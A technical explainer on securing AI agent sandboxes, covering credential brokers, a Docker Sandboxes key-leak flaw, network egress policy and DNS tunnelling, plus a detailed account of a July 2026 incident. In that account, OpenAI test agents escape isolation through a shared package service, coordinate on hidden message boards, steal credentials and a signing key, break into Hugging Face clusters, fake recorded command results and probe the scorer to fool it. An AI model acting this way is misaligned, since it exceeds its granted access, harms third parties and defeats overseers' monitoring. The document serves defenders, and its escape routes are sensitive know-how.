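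Short token lifetimes don't stop a thief who has the signing key. When a company limits its tokens to 15 minutes, the thief can make a new one every 15 minutes, or one that lasts for years if the service sets no maximum. These tokens won't appear in the issuer's log because the issuer never handled them, so an administrator can't revoke them one by one. The company has to replace the key and make every service stop trusting the old one, which also invalidates the legitimate tokens signed with it. Replacing the key takes more work when more systems share it, as the July 2026 incident involving a reused signing key showed.

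Signing keys are often stored with ordinary settings. A web application, for example, typically keeps the key that signs its users' login sessions in the same file as its database password. A developer who gives a coding agent the real settings file to fix a bug may let it log in as any customer. The agent can nearly always do the work with a new test key.

Companies can also keep a signing key in special hardware or in a cloud service that signs on request and never releases the key. A thief then can't copy the key, but a sandbox allowed to request signatures can still get a token that expires long after the sandbox is gone. The signing service therefore has to check the contents of what it signs.

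### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that adds a secret to approved requests, so the sandbox never holds it. Brokers for web requests generally work like this:

1. A program in the sandbox sends a request with a harmless placeholder where the secret would go, or with nothing there.
2. The sandbox's network settings route the request to the broker. The broker has to read the request, so it ends the encrypted connection itself. In Lens' *Credential Bindings*, for example, it does this with a certificate from an authority created for that sandbox.
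3. The broker checks the destination against the operator's policy and works out which secret, if any, belongs to it.
4. The broker fetches the secret from a store on its own side and writes it into the request's header.
5. The broker forwards the request over a new encrypted connection and passes the reply back.

Docker Sandboxes includes such a broker, which runs on the developer's machine. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, it can take a key from the operating system's password store or fetch it from AWS Secrets Manager when needed. With AWS, the login for the secret manager also stays on the host, so code in the sandbox cannot list or read the rest of the store. The broker adds secrets only to encrypted requests. If it gets a secret by running a helper program, that program must not be in a folder the sandbox can write to, because an attacker could replace it and run code on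 the host.

The broker also has to handle credentials that the sandbox adds. NVIDIA (2026) says its OpenShell product strips any credentials supplied by the agent before it adds the real key to a model request. Docker's broker did this incompletely until October 2026. According to stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published flaws, code in the sandbox could send a second credential next to the real one. Some services would then process the request under an attacker's account, and the attacker could read any data in the request.

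A service's replies can also leak secrets, for example by repeating a request's headers in an error message or returning new login tokens when a user signs in. Another October flaw let code in the sandbox receive such tokens unmasked by changing the capitalisation of a server's name. The broker treated the altered name as a different server, but DNS ignores capitalisation.

Docker has tightened the rules for custom secrets, which developers set up for services the product doesn't support by default. In August 2026 Docker said that the broker replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request. A key inserted into the request body could therefore end up in a field that the service stores and later displays. The broker now replaces the placeholder only in chosen headers and masks the secret if it appears in a reply. Docker warns that this masking can miss a secret that the service has split up or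 transformed.

A broker mainly prevents an attacker from copying the secret. If it works, an attacker who controls the sandbox for five minutes leaves without a usable key and can no longer use the secret once the sandbox is deleted. Until then, the attacker can still misuse the secret by sending any request the policy allows, because the broker adds the secret to those requests just as it does for the agent's.

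An attacker who misuses a secret for five minutes can gain lasting access. If the secret is a GitHub token with broad permissions, the attacker may be able to register a login key on the developer's account or make a private repository public. A broker that checks only the destination would allow both requests because they go to GitHub, a permitted site. It also has to check the action, for example by allowing a new pull request but refusing changes to account settings. Docker's network rules can match a request's path, which allows some of these limits, but the operator has to write them.

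### Forwarded SSH agents

An SSH agent is a program, unrelated to AI agents, that holds a developer's private login keys and produces signatures with them on request. Forwarding it into a sandbox makes its socket available there. A program in the sandbox can then log in to a server by requesting a signature from the SSH agent and sending it to the server to check, while the key stays in the SSH agent.

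This gives roughly the protection of a broker. A login signature is valid for one connection only, so an attacker can't reuse it later. While the sandbox runs, though, the attacker can log in wherever the developer's keys work and the network policy allows. A key registered to a developer's GitHub account usually works for every repository the developer can change.

An SSH agent is also a weaker checkpoint than a web broker. In its usual configuration, it signs what it receives without applying any rule about the server or the action. OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation, can ask the developer to confirm each use of a key, and recent versions can restrict a key to named servers. Confirmation is unsuitable for jobs that run unattended.

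Some signatures remain useful to an attacker after the sandbox is gone. Developers can sign commits with their SSH keys, and a commit that an attacker signs through a forwarded SSH agent still appears to come from the developer. The worst case is an SSH agent that holds the key of a certificate authority, which an organisation uses to issue login certificates. With one signature from that key, the attacker can create a certificate that works for as long as they specify, unless the servers set a limit.

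Docker Sandboxes forwards the socket by default, but for kits in the newest format it does so only if the kit requests it. A kit is a package that defines an agent or tool and what it needs, including its network destinations and credentials.

### CVE-2026-136998

In November 2026 Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that Docker's broker could send a developer's key to an attacker. When a developer first runs a third-party kit, Docker asks the developer to approve the credentials the kit requests and the internet domains that may receive them. Docker saves the answer in a file on the host, so an approval lasts longer than any one sandbox. Docker had promised in its documentation since at least August that a kit requesting additional domains would need new approval.

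SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the affected versions recorded the approved domains but did not verify them on later runs. IT之家's *请升级* explains that the software checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic. The kit declares where the key should go, so someone who controlled a kit could publish an update that named their own server, and the broker would send the real key there without asking the developer again.

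Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub keys among those put at risk by the Docker Sandboxes flaw. The flaw affected 13 service integrations that shared the same code, including those for Google, Cursor and Mistral. According to PCQuest, the affected versions run from 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0, which Docker released with the fix on November 30, 2026. Endor Labs rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10, according to *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026).

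The attack needed no container escape, and the key never entered the microVM. The broker relied on the destination check to prevent copying of the key. Without that check, an attacker could get a copy that stayed valid after the developer deleted the sandbox. This was worse than misuse through a working broker, which ends when the sandbox is deleted.

Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations and keeps separate lists for API keys and for tokens obtained by signing in. It treats an approval that lists no destinations as missing. Updating does not disable a key that has already leaked, and Docker's log can't show whether a key leaked, because it recorded the connection as allowed without noting that the broker had added a key. Kennedy demonstrated the attack with a test key, and PCQuest found no confirmation of widespread exploitation. Anyone who ran third-party kits on an affected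 version would do well to replace the keys, or at least check the providers' usage records.

By default, Docker accepts kits only from its own registry, Docker Hub, and it lets publishers sign them. Neither measure would reliably stop this attack, because if a publisher turned malicious, their update would still come from the usual registry with a valid signature.

### Three ways to let an agent push code

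An agent that fixes a bug usually has to push its changes to a repository, and the operator can authorise this in several ways. The simplest is to put the developer's account-wide token in the sandbox. As the Nx attack showed, this is also the most dangerous, because the token works for every repository the account can change and often has no expiry date.

An operator can also give the sandbox a token for a single repository. GitHub lets a company register an app that creates such tokens, each valid for an hour and limited to chosen permissions. Code in the sandbox can still copy the token, but after a five-minute job the copy gives access to that one repository for at most 55 minutes, and the operator can revoke it sooner. The app proves its identity with a private key that doesn't expire by itself. This key is effectively a signing key, so the program that requests the tokens must run outside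 the sandbox.

A broker keeps the token out of the sandbox, but the token may still cover the whole account. Docker's suggested setup for GitHub uses the developer's existing login on the host, which normally covers all of the developer's repositories. A hijacked agent can't copy that token, but it can still act on the other repositories in any way the token and the policy allow. An operator can avoid this by giving the broker a token limited to one repository.

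| Method | Can an attacker copy the token? | Reach during the job | Token's use after a five-minute job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account-wide token in the sandbox | Yes | All the account's repositories | Until someone revokes it |
| One-repository, one-hour token in the sandbox | Yes | One repository | Up to 55 minutes |
| Broker with an account-wide token | No, if the broker works | All the account's repositories, unless the policy is narrower | None |
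| Broker with a one-repository, one-hour token | No, if the broker works | One repository | None |

Code that the agent pushes stays in the repository whichever of these methods is used. A malicious change to a build script could later run on a company's build servers, which may hold secrets that grant more access than those in the sandbox. A broker that checks only request addresses can't stop the agent from pushing to the main branch, because Git sends the branch name in the request body. The hosting service can prevent this by refusing direct pushes to that branch and requiring a person to approve each change.

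## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in temporary containers broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The agents reached the internet through a package service that all their containers shared, and moved through Hugging Face's systems using stolen credentials and privileged pods that mounted the host's file system. A mounted Docker socket was not the reported cause. Much of what the agents left behind outlasted the containers, including a stolen signing key that a separate run used six days later.

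OpenAI described the incident in a technical report on August 26. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study of what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
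|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent wrote the first known file to OpenAI's package service |
| May 12 | An agent left the first note for other agents there |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator access to the service |
| July 4 to 6 | The service failed, and OpenAI rebuilt it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board |
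| July 11 | Agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| July 12 | Agents had administrative access across several Hugging Face clusters |
| July 13 | Agents stole the package service's signing key, and Hugging Face shut them out of its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| July 19 | A separate run used the stolen signing key |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and began the main clean-up |
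| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role |

### One package service for every container

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a given weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do without them.

OpenAI's research platform created a new container for each run. Some runs lasted for days, far longer than the five-minute jobs in the earlier examples. OpenAI intended each container to be isolated from the others and from the internet, but the agents had to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet for the containers, and many of them logged in to it with the same credential.

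The agents therefore had a place they could all write to, and a machine with internet access that acted on their requests. As Wijk and colleagues point out, Artifactory does not separate its users' activity, so an agent could see which packages other agents were fetching even before any of them tried to communicate.

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198, so the agents that looked for another way to pass were mostly those with tasks that may be impossible.

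The incident happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with very large budgets. In its later experiments, models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by as much as a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would behave this way, but better evidence of what an agent, or an attacker directing one, can do with a shared service.

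### Notes, users and tampered images

On May 12 an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that an agent in another container might have the file, and wrote a note into the package service asking for an upload. The next day other agents began to find notes like this and add their own. The credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files, so they did not have to exploit any flaw.

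By May 26, agents had used information on this improvised message board to help find a flaw that let them make the service fetch internet addresses they chose. At about that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board.

On June 26, agents used another flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. Within half an hour they had created two administrator users, and over the following week they installed plugins that let them run commands inside the service. The users and plugins were part of the service, so deleting the containers that had created them would not have removed them.

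A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The volume of activity brought the service down on July 4. The next day responders found an unauthorised user, the plugins and other changes, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI started a fresh copy on July 6, blocked the route the agents had used and stopped giving new containers the shared credential.

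The fresh copy of the package service had none of the old notes, users or plugins, but agents reached the internet through it early on July 8, less than two days after it went online. By that afternoon they were leaving each other messages in the names of its folders. According to OpenAI, the agents behind this new message board ran on a model that had been in training while the first board and the earlier route to the internet existed. OpenAI's review of that training found that rewards had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made the agents more likely to think of the new board. If that is right, one effect of the earlier runs survived in the model, and rebuilding the package service could not remove it.

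Agents also obtained anonymous access tokens, valid for a year, from the rebuilt service. The same day, they tried and failed to gain administrator rights. Another agent replaced a trusted container image in the service's cache with its own, hoping the machine it had been told to attack would load it. OpenAI found no sign that any container ran the substitute, but it would have stayed in the cache after that agent's run ended.

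### How agents passed work on

Wijk and colleagues focused on July 7 to 13 and found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's platform sometimes reset a container, which returned its agent to an earlier state. The board was outside the containers, so an agent's posts remained there after a reset. Agents therefore began saving copies of their notes on the board. One agent found messages that it had written before a reset and did not remember sending.

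Work could also pass from one run to the next. The agent that started the new board was working on an impossible task when an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. The first agent posted an encoded file of its findings and projects. The second agent read the file and then directed projects involving hundreds of agents.

Some agents tried to find out how the test's scorer worked, which an agent cannot normally observe because its run ends when it submits an answer. They left scripts in their containers that would post to the board when the scorer started, after the agents' own runs had ended. One script revealed the beginning of the command that launched the scorer. The scripts needed only the short interval between the agent's last action and the deletion of its container.

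At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended these runs, but they do not know what. Activity fell sharply, but other agents kept using the stolen credentials and downloaded Hugging Face's source code almost a day later. Another group of agents found the board after July 13 and copied its conventions, including a method of signing messages.

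The study describes its limits in detail. OpenAI chose the period studied and could redact the text. The researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and caught it making errors. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had faked the recorded result of a command. All the fakes the researchers found were small tests, but an operator investigating an agent should not rely only on records that the agent's own code could alter.

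### From one worker to several clusters

The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers that ExploitGym expected, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as a search for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

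On July 9, agents took control of a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running in a Modal sandbox. The agents got in because the customer had left the program open to anyone, and Modal's isolation held. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of the sandbox as "an external launchpad for the agent". The sandbox also gave the agents a base that OpenAI could not delete.

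The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make the Hugging Face server processing it return its own environment variables, which included production credentials. That afternoon, agents used a different flaw in the same processing system to run a command on one of these servers, which Hugging Face calls workers. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

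A script on the compromised workers read its instructions from a public dataset and uploaded the results there, so it did not depend on any one agent's container. The script also collected the node's cloud role credentials from the metadata service.

At least one of those node credentials gave little access. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used it to identify itself to the cluster as the worker's node and could read the details of that node and its pod. The cluster denied its attempts to list other parts of the cluster or read stored secrets.

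Other identities on the same machines had much wider permissions. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, an account based on Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the agent requested tokens for the service accounts of a storage driver, the software that attaches disks to pods. The tokens were valid for 24 hours, and the driver's role could create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agent created a privileged pod with the host's file system mounted and became root on the node. It then set up self-restarting pods on eleven nodes, so deleting pods would not have been enough to remove it.

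An agent gained administrator access to other clusters with a stored credential. Shortly before midnight on July 11, it used a worker's service account to read the credential of a connector, a service Hugging Face's staff used to reach their clusters. The credential let the agent list about 54 connected clusters. It was shared between clusters and had full administrator rights, according to trackr.live, and the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second. Early on July 12, agents created a privileged pod in another connected cluster, with access to the host machine's files, processes and network.

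According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to get from one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters. The storage driver's tokens would have stayed valid for almost twice that long.

The agents also took secrets that worked outside the clusters. They used Hugging Face's signing key to make a token, then used the token to download a private 731 MB file of test material. They used a key for the company's private network to connect the sandbox at Modal to that network, then downloaded four private code repositories. They also opened a draft change to another private repository. Nobody merged it, but opening it caused the company's build system to run their code once.

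Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports roughly 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and no other customer content, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company found no tampering with public models or with the software it publishes.

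The agents stored their tools and the files they stole in public Hugging Face repositories, so some of the stolen material is now beyond anyone's control. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence team catalogued 544 objects in two of these repositories and retrieved 510. Others could have copied the same objects before the repositories disappeared.

### The signing key that a later run found

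On July 13, agents exploited another flaw in OpenAI's package service, ran code inside it and copied the key that signs its administrator tokens. They used the key to make a token that the service accepted. Agents also left an encrypted copy of the key in the service's cache, along with the means to decrypt it and code for making tokens. Anyone who could reach that part of the cache could read its contents without logging in.

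On July 19, agents in a separate run, powered by a different unreleased model, found this material. They decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which the service also accepted. OpenAI observes that they did not need to keep a program running in the service, because they could make new credentials whenever they wanted. The July 13 containers were no longer involved. The key was still valid, and later containers could read the instructions for using it.

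Agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret manager that day, including keys for the package service and credentials for its security monitoring. They used a recently published kernel flaw to break out of one of the package service's containers and become root on its host. They also gained administrator rights over the cluster and created a privileged pod with the host's files mounted. Using stolen cloud credentials, they set up load balancers (services that pass on incoming traffic) that may have exposed part of the research platform to the internet. OpenAI says none of this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, which was already over.

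iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that "containers don't contain" because of kernel flaws. The July 19 kernel flaw supports that view, but the container that failed belonged to the package service, so stronger isolation of the agents' own sandboxes would not have prevented the failure.

### Detection and clean-up

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03, and the agents then read the 956 secrets before responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

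On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced the credentials. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised then that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Forlini (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack for about a week.

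In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders terminated six pods that the agents had created, disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI also reinstalled the compromised nodes and began a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. By July 23, OpenAI had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, but it found one more version running on July 29.

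Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the company's own measures:

- It closed the two flaws in its dataset processing.
- It rebuilt the compromised nodes.
- It replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.
- It tightened its clusters' admission controls, the rules that decide which pods a cluster accepts.
- It changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

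OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research containers and required each one to run in a microVM. At first it blocked all their outgoing traffic. In its new design, high-risk code has no route to the internet except a cached service for specific workflows, and separate sandbox and cluster controls enforce this limit. The company is also adding host monitoring and building tools that can stop a whole class of tests at once.

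OpenAI now has automated monitors read the models' reasoning as well as their actions. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But people had already received an alert on June 27 and let the run continue, so the new rule for responding to alerts may matter as much as the monitors. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

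### Analysis: where a control could have broken the chain

Neither company has published a test of which control would have stopped the agents, so any answer is a judgement from the reported sequence.

The earliest opportunity to intervene was to stop the package service from keeping what agents wrote. If each run had used its own copy, deleted with the container, the notes and extra users would have disappeared too, and the key material from July 13 would not have been there for another run to find on July 19. Separate copies use more storage and make installation slower. Removing the shared credential on July 6 was a weaker version of the same idea, and it failed because an agent could still create folders with the minimal access needed to install packages.

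Separate copies of the package service would not have kept the agents off the internet, since each copy would have had the same flaws. The OpenAI control that would have helped Hugging Face most was a limit on where the package service could connect, enforced by a system the service could not change. On July 9, for example, an agent became root on the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. It got out only by going through the package service. The new microVM requirement makes container escape harder but does not address the route through the package service, so the removal of Artifactory matters more. Even a short allowlist of destinations can leave a route out if one of them forwards requests.

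Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the arrangement a classic failure of segregation, because agents that OpenAI meant to isolate could all reach one component with network access. OpenAI puts more weight on unknown flaws and unexpected coordination. The flaws explain how the agents got out, and no JFrog customer could have patched them in time. But the message board required no flaw. The designers of a platform for testing hacking skills also had more reason than most to assume that an agent would take over any service it could reach.

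Pausing the tests for longer would have been the easiest measure. By July 5 OpenAI knew that someone had gained administrator control of the package service. It restarted the tests two days later, after fixing the known route. If other agents or people had attacked the rebuilt service during a longer pause, they might have found the next flaw before the tests resumed, though nobody can be sure.

Hugging Face's workers processed files that anyone could upload. Such a worker needs the same restrictions as an agent sandbox, with no production credentials in its environment and no service account that can read the cluster's secrets. Those restrictions would have limited the first successful command to one worker and the data passing through it. The refusal of the node credential shows that narrow permissions held up against these agents, at least where Hugging Face's clusters applied them.

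Later in the chain, an admission rule against privileged pods and host mounts would have blocked the route from the storage driver's permissions to root on the node. Stopping the jump between clusters would have needed a different control, because an administrator can usually change a cluster's admission rules. If each cluster had had its own connector credential with limited rights, stealing one would not have given access to the other clusters.

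The signing key is the hardest case. OpenAI could have made the leftover copy useless by replacing the key after July 13, but it did not yet know the key had been stolen. Keeping the key in a signing service would have stopped the agents from copying it, but without a limit on token lifetimes, they could have left a long-lived administrator token in the cache instead.

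## Network policy for agent sandboxes

Code that has read a secret in a sandbox must send it out before an outsider can use it, and an attacker needs a connection to direct that code. Both usually depend on egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox. A network policy is a set of rules about which connections a workload may make. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents got out through the package service, a connection that OpenAI's rules allowed.

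### Denying by default

Under a default-deny policy, a sandbox can make only the connections that the operator has listed. A looser policy blocks listed destinations and allows the rest. The setup in *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a guide to checking AI-written code on Google's Kubernetes service, takes this looser approach. It blocks the metadata address and internal network ranges but leaves the public internet open so that builds can fetch packages. This protects internal systems, but code that has found a secret can still send it to any public server.

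Common defaults are even looser. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod can make any outbound connection until a policy restricts it. Vercel, a cloud company, starts its sandboxes with unrestricted access to the public internet. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists egress control as one of three mandatory measures, because without it a hijacked agent can send data out or give an attacker a remote command line without exploiting another flaw.

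Suppose a coding agent runs in a Kubernetes pod and needs a package mirror (a local copy of public packages), a model service and one code repository. A default-deny policy for it could look like this:

| Destination | Rule |
|---|---|
| Package mirror | Allow downloads, refuse uploads and administration |
| Model service | Allow one exact host name, through the credential broker |
| Code repository | Allow requests for that repository's path only |
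| Name lookups | Allow one resolver, which answers only for the permitted names |
| Metadata address | Deny |
| Other pods | Deny, except a test database started for the same job |
| Cluster's API server | Deny |
| Everything else | Deny |

The last row already covers the metadata address, other pods and the API server. Explicit denials are still worthwhile where the software supports them, because someone may later add a broad rule, such as "any address on port 443", to fix a failing build. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes such denials in the system METR uses to test AI models. They block the metadata address, the separate address from which pods on AWS can fetch their own roles, and the internal network, regardless of an individual test's settings. Blocking the metadata address also protects against code that can request an IMDSv2 session token for itself.

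A rule for a single repository has to match the path in each request, because all repositories on GitHub share a host name. A proxy can read the path only if it decrypts the connection, as a credential broker does. On the large code hosts, METR's proxy also filters by action, allowing requests that copy a repository but blocking those that push changes. An agent that has to push needs another rule for its own repository.

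METR's sandboxes need no route to a model service, because a trusted program outside the sandbox makes the model calls. Coding agents often run their own program inside the sandbox, in which case the network policy has to allow connections to the model service's host.

### Enforcement outside the sandbox

The operator has to enforce these rules somewhere that code in the sandbox cannot reconfigure. In Docker Sandboxes, for example, the agent can become root inside its microVM, so it could switch off a firewall there. Docker's *Local policy* explains that traffic can leave only through a proxy on the host, which applies the rules.

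Checks in the agent's own program are also too weak. NVIDIA points out that the program can inspect a command before running it but cannot control the processes that the command starts. The IBM team used this gap to get past the GitHub assistant's list of approved commands.

METR's strictest setup for Kata Containers gives the virtual machine no network card. A relay inside the virtual machine passes each connection to a proxy on the node, and the node answers name lookups with placeholder addresses, so the virtual machine never receives a real one. In METR's other proxied sandboxes, ordinary settings direct programs to the proxy. The agent could change these settings, but a program that doesn't use the proxy cannot reach even the permitted hosts.

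A sandbox can lift its own network restrictions if its service account can edit network policies, which Kubernetes stores in the API server. Policies usually select pods by label, so an account that can create pods could also evade them by starting a pod with the labels of a less restricted workload. METR's cluster-wide denials prevent this evasion by covering every pod in the sandbox namespaces, whatever its labels. AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network policy capabilities* describes administrator rules that the owner of a namespace cannot override.

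### Kubernetes NetworkPolicy

A NetworkPolicy selects a group of pods and lists the connections they may make. To deny outbound traffic by default, an operator creates a policy that selects every pod in the namespace and lists no outbound connections, then adds policies for the permitted destinations. Policies can only add permissions, so one broad rule allows traffic that the narrow ones leave out.

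The cluster's network plugin enforces network policies, but some plugins don't support them. With those plugins, Kubernetes accepts a policy, but it has no effect. An operator can check whether a policy is enforced by trying a forbidden connection from inside a sandbox.

Network rules can also take effect after a pod has started. Kubernetes requires a plugin that has processed a policy to apply it to new pods before they start, but a pod created before the plugin has finished processing may run unprotected for a time. This is a risk for platforms that write a new policy for each sandbox. AWS's plugin is less strict in its default standard mode, where every new pod starts with all traffic allowed until the plugin has loaded the rules, according to AWS's *Restrict Pod network traffic with Kubernetes network policies*. A short gap hardly matters for a web server that runs for months, but a malicious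 package in a five-minute job might act within it. AWS also has a strict mode, in which pods start with all traffic denied.

Pods on the host's network are a bigger exception. They use the node's address, so most plugins cannot distinguish their traffic from the node's and do not apply policies to these pods. AWS's strict mode does not cover them either. The Kubernetes rules that reject privileged pods also reject host networking, so enabling those rules helps here too. Cilium, a widely used network plugin, offers another remedy. Its *Host Policies* describes separate rules for nodes that also apply to pods on the host's network.

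An ordinary pod can connect to the node it runs on regardless of network policy, so any service listening on that node has to authenticate its callers itself.

NetworkPolicy matches addresses and ports, not domain names, so it is awkward to use for a site such as GitHub, whose addresses can change. Cilium can match domain names, and it tracks a site's current addresses by monitoring DNS lookups. Kubernetes' *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* demonstrates this with two sandboxes that have different labels. Only the first is allowed to reach GitHub, so cloning a repository fails in the second until the operator adds a rule for the second. Cilium can also record each refused attempt with the sandbox and the destination, which the standard NetworkPolicy cannot do.

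### Unix sockets

A default-deny policy does nothing about a mounted host socket. Network rules of this kind act on packets, which carry addresses and ports. A Unix socket has only a file path, and the kernel passes the data directly from one process to the other, so there is no packet to filter. (Seatbelt on macOS does treat these connections as network use, but it checks each process's requests to the kernel, not packets.)

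The Docker daemon has the host's network access, so code in a sandbox with no network could use a mounted Docker socket to have the daemon fetch an image from the internet or start a sibling container on the host's network. The sandbox's own rules would apply to neither action. Docker also lists the forwarded SSH agent as a separate connection to the host.

### Broad wildcard domains

Docker Sandboxes offers three starting policies. Open allows all traffic. Locked Down blocks everything, including the model service, so the agent can't work until the user adds rules. Balanced, which the product highlights when it asks the user to choose, blocks traffic by default but allows a list of AI services, package registries, code hosts and cloud services.

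The allowed domains include the wildcard `*.googleapis.com`, which Docker warns covers many services besides AI. One of them is Google's cloud storage, where anyone can open an account. An attacker could create a storage area there, and code in the sandbox could upload files to it through a permitted domain. Since version 0.35.0, Balanced has also allowed Azure's file storage by wildcard, which has the same weakness.

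Users can remove entries they don't need. According to Docker's *Policies*, a deny rule overrides an allow rule regardless of which is more specific, so users can also keep a wildcard and block a single host under it.

Exact names are better, but they still allow access to everything a site hosts. In Docker's example, allowing `github.com` makes other users' content as reachable as the developer's own. Docker also acknowledges domain fronting, in which the visible part of an encrypted connection names a permitted site while the request inside is for another. A proxy that decrypts the request can compare the two names.

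METR's strict mode doesn't allow wildcards, and for most permitted hosts its proxy passes only requests that fetch data. This prevents ordinary uploads, but METR notes that data can still leak through the address of a requested page.

### Name lookups in AgentCore

Before connecting to a name such as `github.com`, a program asks a domain name system (DNS) resolver for the matching address. A resolver that doesn't have the answer asks the server responsible for the domain, which the domain's owner controls. The owner can therefore see these lookups and choose the replies. In DNS tunnelling, code in a sandbox hides data in the names it looks up under the domain and receives instructions in the replies, which can work even if the sandbox can't connect to the owner's server directly.

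AWS originally described the sandbox mode of AgentCore's code interpreter as offering "complete isolation with no external access". On September 1, 2025, BeyondTrust reported to AWS that the mode still allowed public DNS lookups. BeyondTrust later showed that an attacker could use these lookups to run commands in the interpreter and copy out any files that the interpreter's role could read. AWS deployed a fix on November 1 but withdrew it, and in December told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead. Unit 42 also found the gap and reported it in November.

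BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026. AWS responded that the service was working as expected, because the interpreter needed lookups to reach Amazon's storage service. It recommended VPC mode for complete isolation, which connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls. AWS closed the channel in sandbox mode on April 15, so reports from March that it had declined to fix the problem are out of date.

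Gebala tested the modes on April 26 (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). Sandbox mode no longer resolved outside names, and the only tested address it could reach was the storage service. VPC mode still resolved outside names, even though the test network had no route to the internet, because AWS's resolver looks up public names for private networks by default. The lookups failed once Gebala added AWS's DNS firewall with a list of permitted names. AWS had suggested that filter to Unit 42, but customers who moved to VPC mode without it still had the DNS gap that AWS had closed in sandbox mode.

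An operator who filters DNS lookups also has to filter connections. AWS's *Network architecture*, which describes a sample coding agent, notes that a DNS firewall does not stop a program from connecting directly to an IP address.

Kubernetes clusters can have a similar gap. A default-deny policy also blocks DNS lookups, so operators commonly add a rule that allows the cluster's DNS service, which usually forwards queries for outside names. In the Cilium demonstration, the sandbox that could not clone a repository from GitHub could still look up GitHub's address. A safer design uses a resolver that refuses any name the policy does not allow. Docker's *Default security posture* describes such a resolver in Docker Sandboxes.

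### Permitted services that reach further

After the DNS fix, AgentCore's sandbox mode could still reach Amazon S3. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* shows that an interpreter could read and write buckets belonging to other organisations, even without an IAM role, and could receive commands through a bucket. Sonrai Security does not call this a vulnerability, because S3 access is a documented feature and AWS can't know which buckets a customer needs. It recommends VPC mode with a rule that names the permitted buckets. AWS's *Resource management* now describes sandbox mode as giving "limited external network access", and AWS's automated compliance test, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails interpreters in either sandbox or public mode.

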